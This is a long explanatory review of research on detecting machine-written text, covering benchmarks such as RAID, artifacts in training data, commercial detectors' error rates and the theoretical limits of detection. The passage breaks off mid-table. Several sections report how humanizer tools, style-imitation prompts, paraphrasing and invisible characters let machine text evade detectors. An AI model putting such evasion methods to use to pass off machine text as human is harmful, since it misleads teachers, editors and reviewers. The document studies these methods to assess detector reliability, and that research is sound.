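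A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Suppose "the" and "a" have raw scores of 6 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. If only "the" has already appeared, a penalty of 1.2 lowers its score to 5 (6 ÷ 1.2) and its probability to 73%. Ordinary prose often repeats words like "the", so a scoring model that applies no penalty gives them high probabilities. It gives the substitutes lower probabilities, much as it does a person's word choices.

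Adding this penalty cut detection by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, some detectors went from perfect to useless:

| Detector | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | ChatGPT, random sampling: 100% | MPT, greedy with penalty: 14% |
| Binoculars | GPT-4, greedy: 100% | Mistral, random sampling with penalty: 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-4, greedy: 100% | MPT, random sampling with penalty: 0% |
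| RADAR | GPT-2, greedy: 100% | Mistral, random sampling with penalty: 40.3% |

The generator changes along with the settings in each row, so the penalty doesn't explain the whole drop. The penalty also makes RAID's comparison of open and closed models uneven, because Dugan and colleagues could apply it only to open models. Half of the Mistral and MPT texts were generated with it, and none of the GPT-4 texts were.

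The Grover study found that the cut-off for unlikely tokens changes how easy a text is to detect, and RAID later showed that such settings also affect ready-made detectors. People who use a chatbot's website usually can't change these settings, but anyone who runs an open model can.

### Order of generation

Only diffusion models, which fill in and revise many positions in a text at once, have a sharply different architecture. They are no longer confined to research. The newsletter The Sequence names LLaDA, Gemini Diffusion and the commercial model Mercury as the systems that define the field.

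Tarım and Onan compared LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which writes from left to right. For each of 500 scientific abstracts, they had both models rephrase the abstract and write a new one from the title alone. They measured the perplexity of the results with GPT-2.

| Text | Perplexity when rephrasing | Perplexity when writing from the title |
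|---|---|---|
| Human original | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| LLaMA | 18.4 | 25.3 |
| LLaDA | 44.6 | 17.3 |

A detector that only looked for low perplexity, meaning predictable text, would have caught LLaMA's rephrased text and missed LLaDA's. When the models wrote from a title instead, LLaDA's text was more predictable than LLaMA's, so the same detector would have caught it more easily.

The rephrasing result may simply reflect how much of the original wording LLaDA kept. By two standard measures of word overlap, its versions were closer to the originals than LLaMA's were, and a text that keeps much of a person's wording will have a perplexity close to that person's. If copying explains the result, we can learn little from it about the effect of the order in which LLaDA writes.

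Tarım and Onan nevertheless conclude that diffusion text leads to high false negative rates in existing detectors. They used perplexity and similar measures instead of running a detector, and they report no false negative rate. The paper also misreads one of those measures, the variation in sentence length. For abstracts written from the title, LLaMA scored 0.307, much closer to the human originals' 0.334 than LLaDA's 0.184, but the discussion describes LLaDA as closer.

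Both models always used their most predictable setting, and no text was longer than 128 tokens. The study still shows that perplexity alone is a poor way to identify diffusion text, but it doesn't establish how well a working detector would do. A detector trained on examples of LLaDA's text might learn to recognise it, as it would with any other model family.

### Altered text

RAID also contains altered copies of every machine text. The results for six detectors depended on the kind of change:

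- **Characters.** Swapping some letters for look-alikes from other alphabets cost five of the detectors an average of 41 points. GPTZero lost only 0.3.
- **Words.** Replacing some words with synonyms cut Binoculars from 79.6% to 43.5%, but it *raised* the detection rate of the classifier trained on GPT-2 from 56.7% to 79.4%.
- **Whole sentences.** After another model had paraphrased the texts, Originality.ai rose from 85.0% to 96.7% and Binoculars hardly changed. GLTR, an early zero-shot detector, lost 15 points.
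- **Spelling, spacing and missing articles.** Most losses were below 15 points, though the GPT-2 classifier lost between 17 and 24.

The increases are consistent with RAID's other results. The synonyms and paraphrases came from programs built on BERT and T5, which date from about the same time as GPT-2 and were trained on similar data. Dugan and colleagues suggest that these programs made the texts look more like the classifier's training examples. Changing a text therefore doesn't reliably hide it from a detector, and the effect depends on the data the detector was trained on.

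### Training on every model in the test

If detectors fail because text is unfamiliar, one remedy is to train them on more kinds of text. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tried this. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. All the teams could train on the RAID dataset, which covered every generator, kind of text and alteration in the test, so only the individual test documents were new.

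The best entry, from the company Leidos, caught 99.4% of unaltered machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, and Pangram caught 99.3%. Both caught 97.7% of altered texts. Binoculars caught 79.0% of unaltered texts and 71.3% of altered ones.

The contest also allows a comparison of one network, RoBERTa-large, under two kinds of training. With OpenAI's old GPT-2 training, it caught 55.7% of the unaltered texts. When a team trained it on RAID, with extra weight on difficult examples, it caught 98.1%. Most of the failure in the 2024 results therefore came from the training data rather than the network.

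Dugan and colleagues caution that these scores don't mean the detectors will work on unseen models. One entry in the contest was not trained on RAID, and its better version caught 57.1%. For this reason, RAID's public leaderboard lists detectors trained on the benchmark separately.

*WaveDetect* shows how misleading a high RAID score can be. The detector treats the probabilities of successive tokens as a signal, like a sound wave, and looks for regular rhythms in it. Its developers trained one version on all of RAID and another on a smaller part, without the varied sampling and the alterations. They then tested both on newer models that neither version had met. The figures are AUROCs:

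| Detector | RAID, including altered text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect, all of RAID | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.739 |
| WaveDetect, part of RAID | 0.836 | 0.854 | 0.877 | 0.784 |
| Binoculars, no training | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.801 |

The extra training made the detector much better on RAID and worse on everything newer. Dugan and colleagues had predicted in the original RAID paper that developers would specialise in whatever the benchmark covered.

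The leading commercial detectors are trained on a much wider range of text and have improved since 2024. In Epoch AI's recent test, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai all performed well on text that current models wrote in response to plain requests.

### Tests on unseen generators in 2026

*Detecting the Machine* tests how well detectors trained on one generator's text recognise text from others. The training data was HC3, a collection of questions with one human answer and one ChatGPT answer each. The detectors then had to recognise answers from five open models absent from that data: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model wrote 200 answers to HC3 questions and 200 to questions from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

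On HC3 questions, changing the generator reduced detection only slightly. RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on the five new models, compared with 0.999 on ChatGPT. Results varied much more on ELI5 questions. ELECTRA, another small network, stayed between 0.910 and 0.968, while DeBERTa fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, which is close to guessing. The paper concludes that a change of domain (the subject and kind of text) harms detection more than a change of generator.

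RoBERTa would still make many false accusations in some cases where its AUROC looks good. To catch 95% of Llama 3.1's answers to HC3 questions, it had to flag 3% of the human answers. But to catch 95% of the small Qwen model's answers to ELI5 questions, where its AUROC was 0.858, it had to flag 41% of the human answers.

"Domain" may be the wrong word for what changed, however. About 69% of the HC3 pairs also come from Reddit's "explain like I'm five" forum, so the subjects and style of question overlap heavily. DeBERTa mainly failed on the human answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave those in ELI5 an average machine score of 0.85, compared with 0.22 for those in HC3. Differences in how the two collections were prepared may have caused this. DeBERTa is also difficult to train reliably, which may partly explain the failure.

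The study also tested the prediction that a model's texts would be harder to detect the further they lay from ChatGPT's in a network's internal representation. More distant texts instead tended to be easier to detect, though the correlation was mostly too weak to rule out chance. The two Qwen models were the closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest drops in detector performance. Vocabulary change seemed to work as a warning for scientific abstracts, but a measure of distance that works in one setting may fail in another.

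The trained detectors in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) learned from a much broader collection, RAID. They were then tested on CHEAT, which consists of abstracts of scientific papers, and M4, which covers many kinds of text and several languages. GAN-BERT is a version of BERT that also trains on artificial examples. The "contrastive" detector is Sandhan and colleagues' own, and it learns to represent texts of the same class similarly and human and machine texts differently. Each cell gives the share of machine texts caught, then the share of human texts wrongly flagged.

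| Detector | RAID | CHEAT | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.9% / 11.8% | 99.2% / 45.7% | 58.7% / 25.8% |
| GAN-BERT | 97.8% / 8.5% | 93.9% / 26.8% | 73.7% / 21.5% |
| Contrastive | 94% / 0.9% | 98% / 2.0% | 4% / 1.8% |
| Binoculars | 79.7% / 10.9% | 99.5% / 4.7% | 44.5% / 1.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 2% / 0.4% | 9% / 0.3% | 0% / 0.02% |

Unfamiliar text can make a detector flag human writing or miss machine writing. On CHEAT, BERT still caught nearly all the machine abstracts but flagged almost half of the human ones. The contrastive detector had close to ideal results on CHEAT, but on M4 it missed 96% of the machine texts, while flagging few human ones.

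Sandhan and colleagues attribute the collapse on M4 to longer, more informal texts with more digits and unusual characters, and give Reddit as an example. That can't be the whole explanation, because RAID contains Reddit posts too. New generators are an unlikely cause, because M4's English texts come from ChatGPT, Cohere, GPT-3 and BLOOMZ, and only BLOOMZ has no counterpart in RAID. The result is therefore better evidence that detectors struggle with a new dataset than that they struggle with unseen models.

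Fast-DetectGPT's figures have a different cause. In the 2024 tests, it caught 73.6% of RAID's machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. Here it flagged almost nothing, human or machine, which suggests that the threshold was far too strict for these texts. A detector's scores can remain useful even when its threshold is wrong. In *Detecting the Machine*, for example, a RoBERTa model trained on HC3 had an AUROC of 0.974 on ELI5 with answers from Mistral, but its accuracy was only 80%, because the human answers scored higher than those in HC3 and many exceeded the threshold.

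A few examples from a new generator can restore some of a detector's lost performance. The contrastive detector represents each text as a point and keeps one average point for human texts and one for machine texts. Sandhan and colleagues used 25 texts from the new model to move only the machine average, without retraining the detector, and report substantial gains in detecting text from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

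In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven detectors, including RADAR, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on models and subjects that were new to the detectors. They likewise found poor detection rates once they fixed the false positive rate.

### Line breaks, length and other accidents

A trained detector uses whatever separates human from machine text in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with who wrote the texts. The clearest example in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) is the line break.

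Several popular collections pair human abstracts of scientific papers with machine-written ones. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source documents, while the machine abstracts came straight from a model as blocks of prose. A typical line was 76 characters long in the human abstracts and about 480 in the machine ones. In one collection, a program that checked only for a double space separated the two groups with 99% accuracy.

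Voznyuk and Grabovoy built a simple classifier from 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the frequency of commas and line breaks. It had no access to the words themselves. On three collections of abstracts, it scored between 0.951 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect, and beat each of the three full detectors they compared it with.

To find out whether detectors in public use rely on such accidents, they changed the layout of machine-written abstracts without changing a word. One version imitated the layout of the human texts, with line breaks in the same places. The other imitated the machine layout, as a control, because any edit might upset a detector a little. They tested a RoBERTa detector released with HC3, which had correctly flagged 32% to 44% of the original machine abstracts. After subtracting the effect of the control, the human layout reversed 42% to 58% of those correct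 decisions. (The abstract of the paper gives 20–27%, but in the detailed results those numbers are the average fall in the detector's score, from 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

OpenAI's GPT-2 detector also relied on the layout, though less, and RADAR's scores barely moved. The reverse change, giving human abstracts the machine layout, altered at most 2% of correct decisions. These detectors had apparently learned to treat line breaks as a sign of human writing without treating their absence as a sign of machine writing. Machine text could therefore escape detection by accident if someone copied it from a document with fixed line lengths.

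Training on such data can ruin a detector for other uses. RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 on the three collections with the line-break problem, but the same networks scored 0.333 on four collections without it, no better than a program that gives every text the same label. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the formatting differences before training, the average on those four rose to 0.652. The improvement is large, but 0.652 is still poor, so formatting was only part of the problem.

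DeBERTa can't learn this shortcut, because it discards line breaks when it splits text into tokens. It scored only 0.687 to 0.773 on the same three collections. A benchmark with this flaw makes RoBERTa look far better than DeBERTa for a reason unrelated to detecting machine writing. Since DeBERTa discards line breaks, they also can't explain its failure on the ELI5 questions.

Other accidental differences are easier to spot. Chatbots tend to write longer answers than people do, so a detector can score well by counting words. To counter this, *Detecting the Machine* pairs each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length. In RAID, every machine-written recipe had numbered steps and no human recipe did. When Dugan and colleagues removed the worst of these differences and retrained a small RoBERTa, its detection rate fell from 92.7% to 89.7%, a much smaller effect than the line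 breaks had.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable properties of a text, such as vocabulary size and ease of reading, and calculated how much each property contributed to each verdict. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, but did much worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The most influential properties also differed markedly between the two. Much of the human writing in the first benchmark was fiction, and some came from people told to disguise their style, while the human writing in the second came from sources like Wikipedia, Reddit and WikiHow. A classifier trained on the first could easily learn to separate fiction from chatbot prose. The properties that worked best within a dataset were also the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting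 and length.

### Cues that reverse

Some real differences between human and machine writing mislead detectors because they are reversed in a different kind of text. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) shows this with imitations of particular writers.

For the literary part of their test, the researchers took 1,000 passages from each of seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They further trained three open base models on other passages by the same authors, then had the models continue the first 30 tokens of each test passage. For the blog part, they gave four larger models one to three posts by a blogger and asked them to continue another post in the same style.

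Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT text but only 0.087 on literary imitations by the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Its scores still separated human and machine passages well, but in the wrong order. In a random pair with one of each, the human passage looked more machine-like 91% of the time. A plain measure of how probable the text is did almost as badly, with an AUROC of 0.092.

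Gao and colleagues call this a feature-inversion trap. To find the reversed cue, they represented each text as a list of numbers taken from inside GPT-2 and looked for a direction *w* in that space along which the difference between machine and human text changes sign. If *v* is the machine-minus-human difference in ordinary text and *u* is the same difference in imitations, they made the sum of

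(*w* · *v*) × (*w* · *u*)

over many sets of texts as negative as possible. Suppose machine texts score 2 points higher than human texts along some direction in ordinary writing but 3 points lower in imitations. The product is then −6, which marks a strong reversal. Detector performance followed the texts' positions along the direction they found, which suggests that the detectors had been using something close to it.

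Imitation may not be the only cause of the literary results. All three generators were base models, which RAID had already shown to be harder to detect. The human passages came from famous books, which are probably predictable to the scoring models, as the Declaration of Independence is. Both factors would push the scores towards a reversal even without imitation.

The blog results, which avoid both problems, are less dramatic. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.99 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.89 for Claude 3.7, 0.85 for Claude 4 and 0.58 for GPT-4o. It lost most of its ability to recognise GPT-4o's imitations, but it didn't tend to rate human text as more likely to be AI-written. Four of the other six detectors did, with AUROCs below 0.5 for GPT-4o, including one of 0.07.

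A user could correct a reversed detector by swapping its verdicts, but would first need to know that the texts are of the kind that reverses it. Gao and colleagues propose a test for this, StyloCheck, which runs the detector on scrambled texts that have lost their meaning and most other clues but still differ in the reversed cue. A detector that separates these texts well depends heavily on that cue. Across seven zero-shot detectors, the changes in performance that the test predicted had a correlation of about 0.85 with the actual changes.

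## How well do the best detectors work today, and how easily are they avoided?

The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on passages of a few hundred words that a chatbot wrote in response to an ordinary request. They miss more when the user asks for a particular writer's style, and they miss nearly all text that has been through some rewriting tools. Text that a person wrote and a model then polished is a separate problem, because people disagree about how detectors should classify it.

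### Near-zero errors on ordinary text

The strongest case for detectors comes from the BFI study, by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all current in mid-2025, then each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length.

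All four detectors in the study give each text a score between 0 and 1. The table shows their errors at a threshold of 0.5. The ranges cover the four models.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

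RoBERTa caught nearly all the machine text only because it flagged nearly everything.

Jabarian and Imas also report more favorable figures, in which Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of the machine passages in any genre. For these figures, they set a separate threshold for each detector and genre, choosing the one with the largest gap between the share of machine text caught and the share of human text flagged. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. They chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they then measured the errors, which is impossible when the origin of the texts is unknown.

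Originality.ai's two sets of results differ so much mainly because of the novels. The detector gave many machine-written excerpts low scores, but it scored the human ones even lower, so the best threshold for novels was 0.003. It could therefore rank the passages almost perfectly and still miss more than a third of Claude Opus 4's text at a threshold of 0.5.

If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,992 passages, that limit is 0.15%. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-made ideas in long texts, tested Pangram 4 on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Pangram 4 flagged none of them, which lowers the limit to about 0.03% for pages of that kind. This is consistent with the company's own figure of roughly one in 10,000.

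### Setting a ceiling on false positives

A school that can tolerate one false accusation per 200 honest essays needs to know how much machine text a detector will catch within that limit. Jabarian and Imas propose that the school first set the limit, called a policy cap, and then compare detectors by how much machine text they miss. Suppose the school has 2,000 essays that it knows people wrote. A cap of 0.5% allows ten of them to be flagged, so the school sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score.

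RAID's fixed 5% false positive rate works the same way. With either method, the user doesn't need to know how a detector's maker set its own threshold, which makers don't disclose, according to the later version of Jabarian and Imas's study.

The table gives the share of machine passages that each detector missed under four caps, again as a range over the four models.

| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
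|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.0–2.1% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 7.5–51.3% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 100% | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

Pangram clearly did best. GPTZero's drop from 100% to under 3% probably results from how its scores are distributed. It seems to have given about 14 human passages the highest possible score, so any threshold that catches machine text also flags those passages. They make up 0.7% of the human passages, so GPTZero can stay under a 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing.

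The 0.01% column deserves little weight because the study tested only 1,992 human passages. Wrongly flagging just one of them gives a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, and this is the rate the study reports for Pangram. Properly testing a cap of one in 10,000 would require tens of thousands of human texts, similar to those the detector will be used on, since scores vary with the kind of writing.

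### Very short texts

Reviews and social media posts are often shorter than 50 words, as were about 8% of the passages in Jabarian and Imas's study. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages as too short, so the researchers left it out of this part of the study.

Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the short human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews as AI-written, but none of the blog posts or news texts. GPTZero's rates were slightly higher, at 3.0% for Amazon reviews and 3.3% for restaurant reviews. Among AI-written blog posts and reviews, Pangram missed at most 6.7% of any model's texts, while GPTZero missed up to 20%. Both did worse on news, where Pangram missed 22% of the short texts from Claude Opus 4 and GPTZero missed 44%. These figures are probably two and four texts out of nine, since all the news rates are multiples of one ninth.

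The short machine texts may also have been easier to detect than real posts. In one sample in the appendix, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke about people with dwarfism. A spammer would not post that refusal, and it should be easy to detect. Pangram's results on short texts are good, but they come from few examples, and its false positive rate of around 2% on reviews is much higher than its rate on longer passages.

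### Asking for another writer's style

Epoch AI tested newer models and, unlike Jabarian and Imas, included prompts that asked for something other than ordinary chatbot prose. Its human-written sample had 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known authors. The passages were all from before 2022 and were split equally among blog posts, fiction and scientific writing.

For each author, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five of the author's passages and had each model write a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the model's choice. It then gave the same model a short, plain request on that subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain texts. Epoch AI ran all three detectors on every passage at their default settings.

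| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain machine texts missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blog posts | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

On the plain texts, the results of Jabarian and Imas still hold for models about a year newer. The imitations were on the same subjects, so a change of subject can't explain why the detectors missed so many more of them. But the request for an imitation also gave the model about 2,500 words of human prose, which might change its writing even without an instruction to copy the style. The test can't separate the effect of the added prose from that of the instruction.

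Imitation worked far better against all three detectors in scientific writing than in fiction. Epoch AI doesn't explain this, but it may be because scientific prose follows stricter conventions, which leave a model given a few examples less room to revert to its usual style.

The worst result was for Gemini's scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages (48%). With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be from about a third to two thirds. The overall miss rates are more certain, with 90% intervals that run from roughly 8% to 22% across the three detectors.

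If Epoch AI had counted "mixed" verdicts as detections, GPTZero's miss rate on imitations would have fallen from 10.8% to 8.8%, a smaller change than for Pangram. A teacher who follows up on "mixed" verdicts would therefore catch somewhat more imitations than the table suggests.

Pangram's and GPTZero's perfect scores on human writing may slightly overstate their accuracy. Work by well-known authors is easy to find online, and the makers may have trained their detectors on some of it. Originality.ai had 19 false positives, 16 of them in fiction, where it flagged almost one passage in ten. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that an earlier test by the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, found both Pangram and Originality.ai reliable on human texts.

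### Asking for harder words

Seth Layton and three colleagues at the University of Florida presented the harshest assessment of commercial detectors, *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed and had language models write a counterpart to each. They then ran both sets through the five commercial detectors they considered most popular.

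The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) found that false positive rates across five detection tools ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. A low rate of one kind means little unless the other is also low.

Two of the five detectors performed well on the original machine-written papers. When the researchers asked the language models to rewrite the papers with more complex vocabulary, the detectors became much less reliable. The university's article doesn't give the size of the drop or name the two tools that had done well. FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026), a notice from the cybersecurity institute where the researchers work, describes the detectors as "basically useless" after this change. Without the rates for each tool, it is hard to know whether that applies equally to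 the two that had done well.

Tufts and colleagues got similar results with openly available research detectors. They varied the wording of their prompts to the language models and found that moderate effort was enough to evade detection. In some settings, the detectors caught none of the machine text at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers tested no commercial products, so this result has little bearing on Pangram or GPTZero.

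In both studies, as in Epoch AI's, the user needs no special software or technical knowledge, because they only change what they ask the chatbot to write. None of the three studies repeatedly tested drafts against a particular detector until one passed. Anyone with access to the detector could do that, and would presumably succeed more often.

### Rewriting tools

Companies also sell programs, often called humanizers, that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Jabarian and Imas ran all their machine-written passages through one of them, StealthGPT. Pangram then missed 0% to 5% of the passages, depending on the genre and the model, while Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

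A year later, another rewriting tool also defeated Pangram. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) started from 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each. For the first, it was given only the abstract and asked to improve the prose. For the second, it was also given the full article. For the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone.

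Pangram missed under 3% of the fresh abstracts and GPTZero about 15%. Karr and colleagues then ran every version through a program called Undetectable AI. Pangram now missed 96.6% to 98.5% of the three kinds of machine version combined, and GPTZero missed about 96%. Using both detectors would have made little difference.

A much smaller test had results between these. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested three tools on text written by DeepSeek and then "humanized" by a paraphrasing program. Copyleaks caught 71%, QuillBot 58% and GPTZero 52%. That phase of the study used only 49 samples, so the differences between the tools could easily be due to chance.

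Rewriting a text to evade detectors can introduce errors. Jabarian and Imas print several samples rewritten by StealthGPT, including a news story about a bill that failed in the North Dakota Senate by 20 votes to 26. In the rewritten version, the state has no training requirement "thanks to a recent court loss", and the debate is about the federal government. Another sample gained a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" that the original didn't mention. A student or a scientist would have to check for such errors. Karr and colleagues' rewritten abstracts evaded detection almost completely, but they did not examine whether the abstracts still meant the same thing. The rewritten abstracts were longer, averaging 229 words instead of 180, and used fewer long and academic words.

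Cruder tricks, such as inserting invisible characters, work less well against the newest detectors. *IdeaLens* reports that Pangram 4 still caught 99.6% of 496 English texts altered this way. The paper's own detector, which judges a text's ideas, removes such characters before analyzing the text. Paraphrasing weakened that detector most, even though a paraphrase is meant to preserve the ideas.

A high detection rate on altered machine text can mislead if nobody has altered human text for comparison. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) makes this comparison for nine open detectors, with thresholds that flag 1% of unaltered human documents. When invisible characters were added to the human documents, Binoculars flagged 62% of them, and a detector based only on average word probability flagged 98%. Tests on machine text alone would make the second detector look almost immune to this trick,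 although it was reacting to the invisible characters.

Paraphrasing also raised false positives. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human documents and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, though RADAR flagged only 3%. A detector can therefore flag an essay that someone wrote themselves and then put through a paraphrasing program. Whether this is an error is debatable, because the program chose many of the words.

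### When a person and a model both wrote the text

When Gemini was asked only to improve an existing abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the results at a threshold of 0.5 if the original dated from 2013–15, and 80% if it dated from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat these revisions as a stand-in for help that many institutions allow. They conclude that a student who has a model polish their own work runs a higher risk of punishment than one who has a model write everything and then uses a rewriting tool.

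The comparison is fair for these two detectors and this rewriting tool, but "polish" may be too mild a word. The prompt was to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. Gemini wasn't limited to correcting grammar and may have replaced much of the wording. A detector that flags the rewritten text has correctly identified a model's phrasing, but the flag doesn't show who had the ideas or did the research, which is often what a teacher or an editor wants to know.

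A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could set a very low cap on false positives, so that the detector would be unlikely to flag writing that only had help from a tool such as Grammarly. But in Karr and colleagues' data, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of revised recent abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%. Most of the revised abstracts apparently scored well above 0.6. Lighter corrections might score lower, but the study did not include any.

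Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–15. Of the 336 from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry but 27% in theology and 24% in political science. Karr and colleagues think this suggests that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. They do not call the flags false positives, because some authors will have used a chatbot.

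Chatbot use is the more likely explanation, because both detectors passed all 152 of the older abstracts from theology and political science. The usual style of those fields is therefore not enough to cause a flag. Either researchers in these fields have changed how they write within ten years, or many of them now have help from a model. Patrick Traynor, one of Layton's co-authors, claims that no current tool can measure how much academic writing is machine-made. He is right about a detector that flags two thirds of human papers. But one that flags no old abstracts and 15% of new ones has probably picked up a real change, even if it can't tell a model-polished abstract from a fully generated one.

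Editing can change detectors' scores even when a text's author stays the same. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing lowered the machine score on some of the 13 detectors and raised it on others. For seven of them, the shift was large enough to matter in practice by the usual standards. A writer who pays for editing, as many non-native speakers of English do, can't know in advance which way the score will move.

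*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to definitions. When people and models work on a text together, it is unclear what "machine-written" should mean, and few detectors have tried to distinguish the possible cases. Institutions already act on detectors' results despite this. Jessica (2026) reports in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* that organisers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS announced they were rejecting 18% of the submissions to one track without review because the detector Pangram had classified them as fully AI-generated. Rejecting only papers in this category avoided the hardest cases, provided that Pangram can distinguish full generation from heavy revision.

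### Why the results differ so much

The studies disagree partly because they tested different detectors. Tufts and colleagues tested research methods, Layton and colleagues tested five commercial tools of very uneven quality, and Epoch AI tested three leading products. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) compared a range of detection systems and found that almost all of them did well at some tasks, but none did well at every task. Their ranking changed with the dataset and the performance measure. A report that "AI detectors" succeed or fail is therefore of little use without the names of the detectors tested.

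That can't explain why Pangram withstood one rewriting tool in 2025 but failed almost completely against another in 2026. The two studies differ in the rewriting tool, the version of Pangram, the models that wrote the text and the kind of text, and neither varied these one at a time. The rewriting tool is the most likely cause, because Pangram caught over 97% of the fresh abstracts before they were rewritten, so it could evidently handle both the kind of text and the model. Jabarian and Imas predicted a continuing arms race between detectors, language models and rewriting tools, and advised readers not to assume that their figures would last.

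The findings about vocabulary also seem to contradict each other. In the University of Florida study, more complex words helped machine text evade detection, but in Karr and colleagues' data, abstracts with more long and academic words tended to get higher machine scores. The second result is only a correlation, and it comes from a pool that mixes human originals with Gemini's versions. If Gemini tends to add long words, they will correlate with high scores whether or not they affect the detector's scores. Chatbots may also favour a particular band of formal vocabulary, and a request for much rarer words may push the text out of it. Someone could test this by changing only the vocabulary of human and machine texts and running both through the same detectors.

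Thresholds explain part of the remaining variation in results for some detectors. Originality.ai missed either a third of Claude Opus 4's passages or hardly any, depending on whether the threshold was 0.5 or a tuned value. For Pangram and GPTZero, moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 barely changed the results on abstracts. Epoch AI avoided choosing a threshold by using each maker's default verdict, which is what most users see.

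Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. A single evaluation goes out of date quickly, and users may not notice. Epoch AI recorded the exact version of each detector it tested in June 2026 because the makers can update their products without warning.

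## Is there a mathematical limit to detection?

There is a limit, because people and language models can write the same texts, and no detector can tell identical texts apart. The limit is stricter the more the two kinds of writing overlap, but nobody has measured that overlap for human writing as a whole. The limit also depends on how much text the detector is given, so it could be severe for one short post and hardly matter for an account with a thousand posts.

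### Total variation distance

The usual measure of overlap is total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine writes a text in the set and the probability that a person does. TV is 0 if both sources write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose that a product review can only be one of three sentences:

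| Review | Probability from a person | Probability from a machine |
|---|---|---|
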